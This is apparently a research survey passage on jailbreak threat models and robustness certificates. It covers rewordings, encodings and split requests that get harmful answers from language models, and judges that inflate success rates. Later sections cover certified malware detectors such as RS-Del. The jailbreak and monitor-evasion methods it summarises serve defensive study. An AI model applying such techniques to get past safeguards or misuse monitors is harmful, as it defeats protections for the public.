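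- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker receives an input and may change it visibly, as long as the content survives. The pirated boxing match belongs here.
- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may produce anything that seems genuine to a person, such as an advertisement that secretly gives commands to a voice assistant.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may produce anything that carries a certain content or payload. For example, a spam email still has to advertise the product.
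- **Unconstrained input.** The attacker may produce anything at all, like a thief trying to get past the face recognition on a stolen phone.

Malware is a content-constrained input. Gilmer and colleagues find it implausible that malware authors would only alter a malicious file drawn at random. Evasion experiments often impose this limit, which gives the simulated attacker less freedom than a real one. Gilmer and colleagues also cite an earlier distinction between a spammer who wants to get one particular message through a filter and one who would accept any message. A criminal group that has spent months on one piece of ransomware is more like the first spammer.

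Jailbreaks of language models are harder to place in this 2018 classification because the harmful content the attacker wants is in the output. In a benchmark that supplies a harmful request and asks for a disguised version, the attacker is making a content-preserving change. Outside the benchmark, the prompt does not have to contain any particular content, so jailbreaks seem to be unconstrained inputs.

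Rando and colleagues see no meaningful limit on what a jailbreaker may send, because a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt was. For attacks on image classifiers, they think some limit on changes to the original picture makes sense, because replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog makes "dog" the right label and so is not an interesting attack.

I would qualify this for attackers who want something specific. The pupil needs a letter about an absence from school, so in practice she has to convey that somewhere in the conversation, although she can do so in almost any form. Someone who only wants to embarrass a company with a screenshot of its chatbot being offensive has no such constraint.

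### Is intent preservation the true threat model?

The argument for intent preservation is that it describes the limit attackers actually face. A limit on edit distance excludes the handbook request, even though that request would work. A defence meant to stop people getting harmful help should cover the requests that would get them that help.

One objection is that such a threat model is unusable. Rando and colleagues stress that "harmful" has no formal definition, which makes it hard to compare attacks and defences or to measure progress. They recommend that researchers focus on narrower problems with precise definitions. This is a good reason to study simpler threat models, but it does not make those models accurate. Someone who certifies a filter against five changed words is still assuming that attackers will change no more than five.

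Another objection is that there may be no original request to preserve. Many jailbreakers never write a plain version. They may compose a disguised request from the start, or copy one that worked for someone else to see what it produces. Without an original, it is unclear what a certificate's perturbation set should contain.

The defender can reply that nobody needs to have typed the plain request, because anyone who can state a goal can write a plain request for it, as benchmark designers do. Better still, the defender can define the set by the goal, as all requests whose answers would be useful for *g*. The usefulness condition above already does this, since it does not mention the original request.

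This reply works for attackers with a specific goal. For an opportunist who will take any harmful answer, the defender has to combine the sets for every goal that the developers want to block. Rando and colleagues argue that "never produces harmful outputs" is still hard to define or test, because the same knowledge can take many forms. They are responding to the view that the problem is easier than it is for image classifiers, because a language model only has to avoid certain outputs in every context, whereas a classifier must keep giving the right label to each picture.

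So the objection doesn't defeat the threat model if we define it by goals, but it is a more serious problem for certificates based on distance. Suppose a filter provably labels a plain request as harmful, along with everything within five edits of it. A prompt written from scratch may be 200 edits away from that request and from every other request the defender has checked. A new certificate for this prompt would not help if the filter had mistaken it for a harmless one.

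### When no single question is harmful

A more serious objection is that an attacker may not need a harmful answer. The pupil could ask the chatbot how to end a formal letter, what the symptoms of flu are and what schools want to know about an absence. The chatbot has no reason to refuse any of these questions, and the pupil can then use the answers to write the note herself.

*LLM Censorship*, by Glukhov and colleagues, describes such attacks as a set of permitted parts and a structure for combining them. A filter that looks at each exchange separately checks only the parts. But the attack is limited because the attacker needs to know the structure. For example, no developer would stop a model from printing the alphabet, but an attacker would have to know a forbidden text already to assemble it from the letters.

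A later paper, *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* (Glukhov, Han and colleagues, 2024), develops a theory of how much an attacker can learn in this way. It distinguishes two kinds of adversary. A "security adversary" tries to make the model produce a forbidden output, as in an ordinary jailbreak. An "inferential adversary" tries to learn something forbidden from answers that may each be permitted.

They measure the second kind of success by how much the answers raise the attacker's confidence in the truth. If the attacker gives the correct answer to a forbidden question a probability of *p*₀ beforehand and *p*₁ afterwards, the leakage is

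*p*₁ log(*p*₁/*p*₀).

With natural logarithms, a rise from 0.1 to 0.9 gives a leakage of about 1.98. A rise from 0.001 to 0.009 is also ninefold, but gives only about 0.02. The formula multiplies the logarithm by *p*₁ so that the second rise counts for little, since the attacker still has almost no idea which answer is right.

Glukhov and colleagues tested the idea on multiple-choice questions about biology and chemistry that stand in for dangerous knowledge. With one of the two attacking models, splitting the questions produced an average leakage of 0.95 in biology, compared with 0.43 for an ordinary jailbreak method. In chemistry the figures were 0.48 and 0.32, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With the other attacking model, splitting did significantly better in both subjects. Choosing the right answer on a test is far from being able to do harm, so these results are better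 evidence of leaked facts than of danger.

A defender could try to limit the expected leakage from each answer to a small amount *ε*. The total over *k* answers is then at most *kε*, plus a term for dependence between the answers. Even if that term is zero, a limit of 0.1 per answer guarantees only that 20 answers leak no more than 2, which is enough to take the attacker from 10% to 90% confidence.

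Tighter limits hurt honest users. One defence that Glukhov and colleagues analyse returns a blank answer some of the time. If the most revealing question would leak 2 units of information and the limit is 0.1, the model can give a real answer only 5% of the time, so an honest user loses 95% of the expected benefit of asking. Glukhov and colleagues also prove more generally that honest users can lose a lot when what they want to know is close to what the attacker wants to know. In the pupil's case, these users would include anyone who has flu.

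This is a problem for intent preservation as a threat model, and for certificates in particular. A filter may correctly label each question harmless, and a certificate may prove that no small change to the question would alter that label, yet the attacker still gets the harmful help. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that robustness gives "a false sense of safety".

One reply is to limit the claim to the many attackers who need the model to produce something forbidden. Intent preservation describes them even when they build up a jailbreak gradually over a conversation. Glukhov and colleagues note that such jailbreaks still aim at a forbidden output that a filter could catch.

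Splitting up a task and putting the answers together takes skill, which may stop a beginner working alone, but software can do some of this work. Sun and colleagues studied attackers whose own model could divide a task into harmless-looking requests but could not complete it without help from the stronger, protected model.

The most natural way to treat a request split into several questions is to apply the usefulness condition to all the answers together. The questions preserve the intent if the combined answers would serve the goal, even if no single answer would. This works as a definition, but a defender has to know which questions belong together. A jailbreaker can combine the answers anywhere, whereas malware that arrives in parts has to be assembled on the victim's computer, where a detector can look for it.

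If all the questions come from one account, the service can at least examine them together. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes a monitor that searches for clusters of harmful requests across a user's separate conversations. The monitor reduced misuse, but split requests could still often get past it.

The problem becomes harder if the attacker uses several accounts that the service cannot connect. Suppose three accounts each ask one harmless question. They may belong to three strangers or to one person who will combine the answers, but the service receives the same requests either way. Sun and colleagues prove that a defence that relies only on what the service can observe must treat the two cases alike, however accurately it interprets the questions.

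The service may still stop many attacks if honest users keep returning under familiar accounts, because the attacker's new accounts will then stand out. But this advantage disappears once attackers can retry and learn from which requests the service blocks. Sun and colleagues tested ten defences, allowing each to block at most 1% of honest requests for the same pieces of help and 0.5% of unrelated requests. None stopped the attacks within those limits. On kinds of task that the defences had not seen, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all of them by the second.

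They suggest remedies including more reliable ways to link accounts, a cost for opening new ones, and control over how people use the answers. None of these depends on recognising a reworded request.

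## Which rewordings keep a harmful intent, and how is that tested?

In most published jailbreaks, the attacker makes the whole request in one prompt or conversation and changes only its form, which takes less planning than splitting the task across several accounts. Researchers have sorted these rewordings in several ways, depending on what they wanted to explain.

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives two causes for why jailbreaks work. Developers train a model both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these aims conflict ("competing objectives"). A model may also be able to read a kind of text that its safety training never covered, such as a rare language ("mismatched generalization"). A single prompt can exploit both causes, so they don't help much in telling one rewording from another.

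Rao and colleagues sort jailbreaks by the level of language at which they work. Orthographic techniques change the script or spelling, lexical ones rely on particular words or strings, and morpho-syntactic ones exploit sentence structure. Semantic techniques depend mainly on the text's literal meaning, and pragmatic ones on context, such as role-play or persuasion. Rao and colleagues classify the attacker's aim separately, because the same technique can be used to extract hidden information, get harmful content or make an application perform badly.

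MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, groups techniques by the attacker's goal at each stage of an operation. This grouping helps a security team follow an intrusion but is little help in comparing two prompts.

*SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey that also tests 13 attacks on ten models, has the most recent scheme. It sorts attacks into seven types, mostly by how the attacker arrives at the prompt. For example, the attacker may use signals from inside the model, have another language model write the prompt, or vary ready-made templates. These differences affect the resources an attack needs. But different methods can produce the same prompt, and whether a certificate covers a prompt doesn't depend on how it was produced.

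### Four classes and their edit distances

For the purposes of certificates, it is more useful to ask what differs between the plain request and the reworded one. The published types then reduce to four broad classes, though a single prompt may belong to more than one:

| Class | What changes | What stays | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed encoding or language | Spelling, script or language | The literal meaning, if the model can decode it | Small for a few misspellings, otherwise close to the length of the whole request |
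| Paraphrase | Words and sentence structure | Roughly the literal meaning | Anything from one word to nearly all of them |
| Changed framing | The apparent speaker, situation or purpose | The usefulness of the answer, though the literal meaning may change | Usually large |
| Added text | What comes before, after or around the request | The original wording | Exactly the length of the addition |

The edit distance between two texts is at least the difference in their lengths, because each insertion or deletion changes the length by one character and a substitution doesn't change it. Published prompt lengths therefore give a rough idea of how far jailbreaks are from plain requests. *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?* (Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues, 2024) reports average lengths for several kinds of jailbreak. The plain requests averaged 86 characters.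 Prompts from one attack that adds a string of gibberish averaged 193, so the average distance is at least 107 edits. For an attack in which another model writes a new framing, the average was 502 characters, which implies at least 416 edits. Prompts from an attack that adds both a long set of instructions and a meaningless string averaged 2,182 characters, which implies at least 2,096 edits.

A reworded question can also be about as long as the original yet share few words with it, so similar length doesn't show that the two are close. The questions that Addepalli and colleagues wrote themselves averaged 101 characters, only 15 more than the plain requests.

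The success rates that Xu and colleagues report suggest that attackers have good reason to move far from the original wording. Each rate is an average over ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Two attacks that only disturb the surface of the text succeeded 18% and 42% of the time, compared with 27% for ciphers and 30% for translation into other languages. Four attacks built on human-designed strategies, such as persuasion or an innocent-looking task, ranged from 26% to 67%, and one that built up to the request over several turns reached 61%.

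There are too few attacks in each class to rank the classes from these figures. Success rates also differed widely between models. One attack that adds optimised text averaged 58%, but it succeeded at least 91% of the time on six of the models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. Two of those four, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-mini, also had the lowest averages over all 13 attacks, at 23% and 17%.

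### Ordinary questions related to refused ones

Most of these attacks involve deliberate trickery. Addepalli and colleagues tested whether safety training also fails on natural questions that nobody designed as jailbreaks. For each of 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark, they used language models to produce about 1,000 related questions. They made two such sets. One contained paraphrases of the original request. The other contained questions that a harmful answer to the original request would also suit, so they were related to it by answer rather than by wording.

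An original request counted as broken if at least one of its 1,000 related questions got a harmful answer. For OpenAI's GPT-4, that question had to get a harmful answer in at least three of four attempts. Paraphrases broke 41% of the requests on GPT-4, and the answer-related questions broke 82%. On the older GPT-3.5, the figures were 66% and 93%.

A separate test with GPT-4o suggests that the large number of attempts does not by itself explain the result. When the researchers sent each original request 100 times, only 3 of the 100 requests ever got a harmful answer. The figure was 67% with 1,000 paraphrases and 89% with 1,000 answer-related questions. The original requests were repeated only a tenth as many times, but it seems unlikely that ten times as many repetitions would have closed a gap this large.

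GPT-4o nevertheless refused or harmlessly answered most individual questions. On average, 36 of the 1,000 answer-related questions (3.6%) got a harmful answer. That rate is the relevant one for a developer who wants to know how often ordinary users will run into a failure, while the 89% is more relevant to an attacker who can keep trying.

It is less clear that these questions keep the original intent. Addepalli and colleagues measured how similar each question was to the original using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The success rate fell as the similarity rose, but questions at a similarity of 0.7 (the maximum is 1) still jailbroke GPT-3.5 for close to 80% of the requests. At lower similarities, some of the successes may come from questions that had drifted to a related but less harmful subject.

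For example, the pupil who wants a forged sick note might instead ask, "What do schools accept as proof of illness?" This question is related to her request, and a good answer might help her a little, but a chatbot that answers it has not failed in the way it would by forging the note.

Several defences alter the prompt before the model answers it. On GPT-3.5, these defences cut the success rates of three other attacks to 21% or less, but the natural, answer-related questions still succeeded at least 82% of the time, compared with 95% without a defence.

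### Requests without trigger words

If a model refuses a request but answers a closely related one, the refusal may have depended on particular words. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) tested this explanation on AdvBench and HarmBench, two widely used sets of harmful requests. They work at Labelbox, which supplies data for training and testing AI, so they have some interest in finding fault with existing datasets.

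They found that many of the requests contain "triggering cues", their term for words and phrases with obvious negative connotations. They argue that even a minimally competent attacker would rarely write so openly. The requests are also repetitive. More than 45% of the 520 requests in AdvBench were nearly identical to at least one other. With a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with almost 94% of an equally large sample of school mathematics problems.

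Golchin and Wetter then had a language model rewrite the requests without the cues, instructing it to keep the intent and all relevant details. They sent both versions to ten models, including Google's Gemini 3 Pro. An answer to an original request counted as a success if the judge rated it unsafe, but an answer to a rewritten request also had to be rated practical. With AdvBench, the average success rate was 3.86% for the original requests and 87.54% for the rewritten ones. HarmBench gave 10.55% and 79.10%. A third dataset, which they had not used to design the method, gave 3.54% and 88.06%.

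Golchin and Wetter conclude that the cues, not the harmful intent, caused most of the refusals. The effect is large enough that wording probably played a substantial part. But their rewriting changed more than the cues, so the experiment can't show how much of the rise came from vocabulary alone.

Robustness certificates have the same problem. If the starting request *x* comes from a dataset full of trigger words, most requests in a small perturbation set around it will still contain trigger words. A filter could reach very high certified accuracy on such a dataset by learning those words, while being tested on very few requests like those a careful attacker would send.

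### Requests in an invented code

Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) studied changes of encoding under more controlled conditions in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations*. They devised simple rule-based codes, got models to read and write them, and compared each model's responses to the same request in plain English and in encoded form. They decoded the answers before scoring them.

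The codes are reversible, so anyone who knows the rule can recover the original request exactly. This resembles preservation by construction in malware research, but the guarantee is weaker. Li and colleagues point out that a model may still misinterpret the encoded request, even though a reversible code loses no information.

OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini could not use the code at first. It scored 0% on coded versions of three standard tests and gave no harmful answers in code. After training on coded text, it gave harmful answers to 13.3% of 100 AdvBench requests in plain English and 74.3% in code. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude 4 Sonnet learned the code from examples in the prompt, without further training. Gemini 3 Flash's rate of harmful answers was 2.3% in plain English and 43.0% in code, while Claude 4 Sonnet's was 0% in plain English and 12.0% in code.

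Training is a possible confounder. It seems to have weakened GPT-4.1 mini's refusals even in plain English, since the model had refused all 100 requests before training. The training data also included some harmful examples in code. To test their effect, Li and colleagues trained Meta's Llama 3 8B, a small open model, without them. It still gave harmful answers to 40.3% of the coded requests, compared with 1.7% of the plain ones, so the harmful examples don't fully explain the gap. Including them raised the figure for coded requests to 67.7%.

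Two other codes gave similar results on the same model, 73.3% and 66.7%. The failure also extended beyond harmful requests. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with a user's mistaken opinion 52.0% of the time in plain English and 68.7% in code.

These results fit the trigger-word explanation, because the requests came from AdvBench and the code hides every trigger word in them. But the code also changes everything else about how the text looks, so other explanations fit too. Li and colleagues leave open whether the models translate the code internally or learn some shallower correspondence.

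### How can anyone tell that the intent survived?

All three studies treat the reworded request as a version of the original. "Intent" can mean the person's goal, the meaning of the words or the usefulness of the answer, so there are several ways to check whether a rewording keeps it, and they can give different results.

The most direct test is to state the intent of each request and compare the statements. Even people find this hard. *Paved with True Intents* (2026), a study of safety classifiers trained to identify a prompt's intent, used a language model to rate a machine-written description of the intent as a good, decent or bad match for one written by a person. On 100 examples, a domain expert and another human reviewer gave the same rating 66% of the time. The language model agreed with the expert 64% of the time and with the other reviewer 51% of the time.

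Some of this disagreement was about how good the match was. On whether the match was bad, the two people agreed on 80% of the examples, and the model agreed with the second reviewer on 66%. The researchers chose the sample to contain a fixed mix of verdicts, so the rates could differ on ordinary data. Still, if two people disagree on one example in five, a claim that a procedure "strictly preserves" intent needs more support than a single judge's verdict.

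Other tests check the answer. Rao and colleagues used two kinds on applications built for a particular job, such as translation. A functional test, which they call a property test, checks whether the application under attack still does its job. A short program can check that a translator's output is in the right language, or that a summary is shorter than the original. In malware research, by contrast, a functional test checks whether the attack still works. An intent test checks whether the attacker got what they wanted.

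Three graduate students reviewed a sample of 800 attacks on four models from 2022 and 2023. The results depended heavily on the test:

| Model | Stopped doing its job | Did what the attacker wanted |
|---|---|---|
| OPT | 58% | 11% |
| FLAN-T5 | 34% | 20% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34% | 18% |
| code-davinci-002 | 27% | 13% |

OPT looks the most vulnerable of the four models by the functional test and the least vulnerable by the intent test, because it was easy to derail but rarely did what the attacker wanted. The percentages matter little now, since these models are old and many of the attacks aimed at mischief rather than harmful help. The reversal is still a good reason to ask which test produced any published success rate.

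A third approach is to check whether the answer serves the purpose of the original request. Xu and colleagues define success this way. They give their judge the model's answer and the plain harmful request, but not the jailbreak prompt, because rewording may have changed the prompt too much for it to serve as a standard. Their formula for the success rate does include the jailbreak prompt, which may be a mistake. Golchin and Wetter likewise give their judge a description of the original harmful intent, and an answer that serves some other purpose gets a safer rating.

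Addepalli and colleagues gave their judge the reworded question instead of the original request. The judge could assess whether the answer was a harmful response to the reworded question, but not whether it would have helped someone who wanted what the original request asked for. Their 82% is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to ordinary-sounding questions, but weaker evidence about intent-preserving transformations, because the scoring did not penalise questions that drifted from the original request.

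Comparing the answer with the original request comes closest to the usefulness condition, and it doesn't require deciding whether two differently worded prompts mean the same thing. But the result then depends entirely on how well the judge can assess an answer.

### Correct answers and the jailbreak tax

A model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Souly, Lu and Bowen (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, argue that researchers often exaggerate how well their jailbreaks work because they overlook this. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, pairs prompts that ask for specific harmful information with an automated scorer that measures how much useful information the answer gives. They found that earlier scoring methods significantly overstated success compared with human judgments, and that their scorer matched those judgments more closely.

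They also offer an explanation for the overstatement, which is that jailbreaks that get past a model's safety training tend to make the model less capable. Some researchers call this loss the "jailbreak tax". If a model answers a share *b* of questions correctly when asked normally and a share *j* when asked through the jailbreak, the tax is

(*b* − *j*) / *b*.

If a model answers 80% of questions correctly in normal use and 60% under the jailbreak, the jailbreak tax, or relative drop in accuracy, is 25%. Measuring it requires questions with known answers, which researchers seldom have for dangerous subjects, so they usually apply the same transformation to harmless questions instead.

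Li and colleagues' results on harmless tests allow a rough calculation of the jailbreak tax for coded requests, though the researchers did not set out to measure it. The tax varies with both the model and the task. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the trained GPT-4.1 mini scored 62.7% in plain English and 53.0% in code, a tax of about 15%. On a test of school mathematics, it did slightly better in code. The accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, fell much further in mathematics, from 75.0% to 4.7%, a tax of about 94%.

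The size of the tax also depends on the baseline. GPT-4.1 mini scored 79.3% on MMLU before any training on the code, and the tax measured against that score is about 33%. This baseline includes the damage done by retraining, which matters for an attacker who has to retrain a model. On the mathematics and science tests, though, the retrained model did about as well in code as the untrained one did in plain English.

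Golchin and Wetter report almost no loss. After the first rewriting, their judge, a language model, rated between 98% and almost 100% of the unsafe answers as practical, averaged over the models. This seems to conflict with the finding of Souly and colleagues, but newer models may lose less, and the two groups used different attacks. The judge also only read the answers, and nobody tried out the instructions. Since the judges that Wu and colleagues tested often accepted faulty answers, a high practicality score may mean only that the answers looked practical.

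An experiment by Li and colleagues raises the same doubt. They added random errors to the coded requests to see how many Llama 3 8B could tolerate. When they deleted or replaced enough characters, the model failed the harmless tests and also stopped giving harmful answers, as expected if it could no longer read the text. When they inserted characters instead, it scored between 0% and 1% on the harmless tests, but 36% of its answers to harmful requests still counted as harmful. The researchers interpret this as remaining harmful compliance, but the model may have been producing useless text that only looked harmful.

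### How a weak judge inflates success rates

Before choosing a judge, Addepalli and colleagues compared several on 300 questions and answers that people had already labelled. From the error rates they report, one can work out that the human majority considered 110 of the 300 unsafe, which is a true success rate of 37%. Here is what three of the judges would have reported for the same 300:

| Judge | Safe answers called unsafe | Unsafe answers called safe | Agreement with people | Success rate it would report |
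|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with the JailbreakBench instructions | 42 of 190 | 1 of 110 | 86% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini, with the same instructions | 20 of 190 | 25 of 110 | 85% | 35% |
| A later GPT-4o, with different instructions | 9 of 190 | 56 of 110 | 78% | 21% |

The top two judges in the table match human judgments almost equally often, but one gives a success rate of 50% and the other 35%. Someone who wanted an attack to look stronger could raise its reported success rate by 15 percentage points just by switching judges. Addepalli and colleagues chose GPT-4o mini, partly because it rarely labels a safe answer unsafe.

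Inflation is worst when an attack rarely works. If the true success rate is *a*, the judge wrongly accepts a share *f* of failed attacks and wrongly rejects a share *m* of successful ones, the reported rate is

*a*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *a*)*f*.

With GPT-4o mini's error rates, an attack that never works would appear to succeed 10.5% of the time. True success rates of 5% and 80% would appear as 14% and 64%. A weak judge can therefore make a poor attack look promising and hide the difference between a poor attack and a good one.

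Xu and colleagues compared judges by how far their reported success rates were from the rate human reviewers found. The gap was smallest, at 0.34 percentage points, when several language models assessed the answer together, and largest, at 11.66 points, when a single model gave a yes-or-no verdict. A judge can have a small gap and still make many mistakes, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. In the table above, GPT-4o mini comes within two points of the true rate but gets 45 of the 300 answers wrong. Xu and colleagues found that the group of models also agreed best with people on individual answers.

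High agreement can be easy to achieve. The judge that Golchin and Wetter used agreed with the majority of three experts on 90% of 100 answers about safety, while pairs of experts agreed only 82% of the time. This comparison favours the judge, because a majority verdict is less erratic than an individual one. Golchin and Wetter also mention that one label was far more common than the other. If 85 of the 100 answers were unsafe, for example, a judge that called everything unsafe would score 85%. Their results are too large to be explained by judge error, but the validation gives little idea of how often the judge calls a harmless answer unsafe.

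Judges also tend to fail on the same features that jailbreaks exploit. Xu and colleagues found that judges often erred when an answer showed superficial signs of agreement or placed harmful content in a fictional setting. Rao and colleagues had GPT-4 decide whether attacks had derailed an application and found that the attacks sometimes fooled GPT-4 too. Its verdicts matched those of their simple programs on only 61% of about 33,700 outputs, compared with about 51% expected by chance. They call this a paradox, because a model would have to resist jailbreaks to judge them reliably.

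Even a very good judge can mislead when an attacker gets many attempts and one success is enough. If a judge wrongly accepts only 0.1% of failed attempts, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in 1,000 attempts is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

This could affect the headline figures of Addepalli and colleagues, who tried 1,000 questions for each request. Sending the original requests 100 times each produced hardly any successes, so their judge evidently seldom mislabeled a plain refusal as a harmful answer. It is more likely to have mislabeled harmless answers to the reworded questions. They asked GPT-4 each question four times, which reduces the influence of chance in the model's answers but does not help if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

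Requiring more successes per request protects better against the judge's errors, and they report those figures for GPT-4o. At least one of the 1,000 answer-related questions worked for 89% of the requests, at least 10 worked for 68%, and at least 100 worked for 8%. With an error rate of 0.1%, ten false successes for the same request would be extremely unlikely if the judge's mistakes were independent, so the 68% is much harder to attribute to such mistakes. At least 10 paraphrases worked for 38% of the requests.

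## What do certificates against malware evasion guarantee?

Malware authors can add thousands of bytes to a program without breaking it, so a certificate that covers only files of the original length is of little use against them. Huang and colleagues appear to have been the first to certify a general sequence classifier against insertions, deletions and substitutions together. They tested their method, RS-Del, on Windows malware.

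### How random deletion produces a certificate

RS-Del is a kind of randomized smoothing, but it can't use the Gaussian noise that works for pictures. A byte is a whole number from 0 to 255, so adding 0.07 to it does not give another byte. RS-Del deletes bytes instead:

1. Make many copies of the file and delete each byte of each copy independently with probability *p*.
2. Have a base classifier label each copy malicious or benign. Huang and colleagues used MalConv, a neural network that reads raw bytes, and trained it on files thinned out in the same way.
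3. Label the file malicious if the share of copies labelled malicious, *m*, is at least a threshold *v*, normally one half.

With *p* = 0.995, each copy keeps about one byte in 200, but the 1,000 copies used in the vote together contain more than 99% of the file.

Random deletion alone can protect against insertions and substitutions. The proof uses the longest common subsequence of the original and altered files, which is the longest series of bytes that appears in both in the same order, with or without gaps. For ABCDE and ABXDE, it is ABDE. If random deletion removes every byte outside this subsequence, the remainder could have come from either file, so the base classifier must give it the same label.

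Suppose the attacker substitutes *r* bytes. Each file then has *r* bytes outside the common part, and the chance that deletion removes them all is *p*ʳ. For the other copies, a share of 1 − *p*ʳ, the proof assumes the worst, which is that the base classifier labelled all of them malicious before the attack and labels none of them malicious afterwards. The vote share for the altered file is therefore at least *m* − (1 − *p*ʳ), and the file keeps its malicious label as long as

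*m* − 1 + *p*ʳ ≥ *v*.

Solving for *r* gives the certified radius

*r* = ⌊log(1 + *v* − *m*) / log *p*⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down. Substitutions are the worst case, so the same radius holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

With *p* = 0.995 and *v* = 0.5, the radius is 138 bytes if every copy gets the label "malicious" (*m* = 1) and 101 bytes if 90% of them do (*m* = 0.9).

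The certificate cannot exceed 138 bytes, however good the base classifier is. After 138 substitutions, deletion still removes every altered byte from just over half of the copies. After 139, it does so for slightly less than half, and the proof fails. Assuming that the attacker only inserts bytes hardly helps, since the same bound then gives 117 bytes for a 90% vote and still 138 for a unanimous one.

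Huang and colleagues estimated *m* from another 4,000 copies. Each certificate holds with 95% probability, lower than the 99.9% that Cohen and colleagues used for pictures.

### What 137 bytes covers

Huang and colleagues ran most of their tests on Sleipnir2, a set of Windows programs they assembled from public sources. With *p* = 0.995, RS-Del had a certified accuracy of 91% at a radius of 128 bytes. Its ordinary accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 98.9% for the same network without smoothing. The median certified radius was 137 bytes, or about 0.06% of the file.

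Since the ceiling is 138 bytes, the votes on most files must have been almost unanimous, so a better base classifier could hardly have raised the median radius. A higher deletion rate can raise it but lowers accuracy. With *p* = 0.999, the median radius was 688 bytes and ordinary accuracy fell to 83.7%.

Accuracy fell more on VTFeed, a larger set of programs collected from VirusTotal. It dropped from 98.9% to 86.9% at *p* = 0.99, where the median radius was only 68 bytes. The 91% figure would probably not hold for those files.

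A defender can also get a larger radius for malware by accepting a smaller one for benign files. If RS-Del labels a file malicious when the base classifier flags at least 5% of its copies, the median radius for malware rises from 137 to 578 bytes and the radius for benign files falls to 10 bytes. Huang and colleagues adjusted the base classifier to keep false alarms at 0.5%, and the share of missed malware stayed at about 7%.

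Even 578 bytes is small beside most of the attacks they tested. They measured how far each attack moved a file, using 500 pieces of malware from Sleipnir2, and recorded how often it succeeded with and without smoothing. Where there are two success rates, they are for Sleipnir2 and VTFeed:

| What the attack changes | Median edit distance | Success without smoothing | Success against RS-Del |
|---|---|---|---|
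| Header fields that do not affect how the program runs | 17 bytes | 0.6% / 1.0% | 0% / 0% |
| A part of the header that modern Windows ignores | 58 bytes | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| The location of pieces of code | 17.2 KB | 73.8% / 94.1% | 56.7% / 74.5% |
| Unused space in the file | 34.7 KB | 57.9% / 96.0% | 85.3% / 43.9% |
| New sections, copied from benign programs | 2.10 MB | 99.2% / 76.2% | 54.1% / 100% |

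RS-Del reached 91% certified accuracy at a radius of 128 bytes. The median distances of the two attacks that edit headers fall within that radius, but these attacks almost never worked even on the unprotected network, so ruling them out adds little protection. The attacks that did work were between about 100 and 15,000 times larger than the radius.

The file format is partly responsible. Sections of a Windows program are expected to start at multiples of a certain number of bytes, so anyone who inserts content in front of them has to add enough to keep them aligned. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) allowed 4,096 bytes for this in its tests, the largest alignment size among its sample programs.

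RS-Del cannot usefully certify a change of 17.2 KB by deleting more bytes. With a threshold of one half, it would have to keep only about one byte in 25,000. A program of 250,000 bytes, roughly the typical size in Sleipnir2, would shrink to about ten bytes per copy, too few for any classifier to work well.

### Outside the certified radius

Smoothing may still make attacks outside the certified radius harder. The attack that relocates code became less successful on both datasets, although it changes more than 17,000 bytes. Huang and colleagues set *p* to 0.97 for these tests, which limits the certified radius to 22 bytes, so any protection against larger attacks was purely empirical.

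The other two large attacks each became less successful on one dataset and more successful on the other. Huang and colleagues suggest that these attacks add so much benign-looking material that it overwhelms the signs of malice. The VTFeed tests used only 100 files, so small differences on that dataset are weak evidence.

A transfer test gives further reason to doubt the fall from 99.2% to 54.1% in the success rate of the attack that adds sections. Huang and colleagues created altered files by attacking the unprotected network, then submitted them to RS-Del, where the attack succeeded 99.6% of the time. Because this was far more effective than attacking RS-Del directly, it suggests that the direct attack was poorly optimised and that 54.1% understates the danger.

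### The set is also too large

RS-Del's perturbation set leaves out most attacks that work but includes many files that no attacker would use. For a 10 KB file, a radius of 128 bytes covers more than 10⁶⁰⁶ altered files, most of which would probably not run.

Huang and colleagues point out that including broken files doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the proof still covers the working ones. They also think broken files are hard to exclude, since functionally equivalent files are difficult to specify. Rules for permitted changes could exclude many of the broken files, but someone would have to write them. Without such rules, the proof has to allow for the worst 138 substitutions anywhere in the file, including those that would crash the program. The detector may therefore reliably catch working malware at greater distances than the certificate states.

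An oversized set can do harm when the file is benign. Changing a few bytes may make a harmless program harmful, for example by changing the web address from which it downloads updates. If the harmful version lies within the certified radius of the harmless one, the certificate guarantees that the detector will label it benign. The same problem arose with the request to close a window. Lowering the threshold *v* helps because it shrinks the certified radius around benign files.

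### Voting by chunks

Many attacks add content in only one or a few places. *Certified Adversarial Robustness of Machine Learning-based Malware Detectors via (De)Randomized Smoothing* (Gibert, Le and colleagues, 2024) presents a certificate for this kind of change. The method cuts a file into chunks of equal size, between 512 and 4,096 bytes, and a base classifier labels each chunk separately. The file gets the majority label, and a tie counts as malicious. The certificate holds with certainty because the detector checks every chunk instead of a random sample.

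Let *z* be the chunk size, and let *n*ₘ and *n*_b be the numbers of chunks labelled malicious and benign. An attacker who overwrites one continuous stretch of *s* bytes can touch at most

Δ = ⌈*s*/*z*⌉ + 1

chunks, where the brackets mean rounding up. Each of these chunks may change from malicious to benign, which reduces the malicious lead by two. The file is therefore certified as malicious if *n*ₘ ≥ *n*_b + 2Δ.

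Inserted content mostly adds new chunks without changing the old ones, so each new chunk reduces the lead by only one. Gibert and colleagues require *n*ₘ ≥ *n*_b + Δ for insertions.

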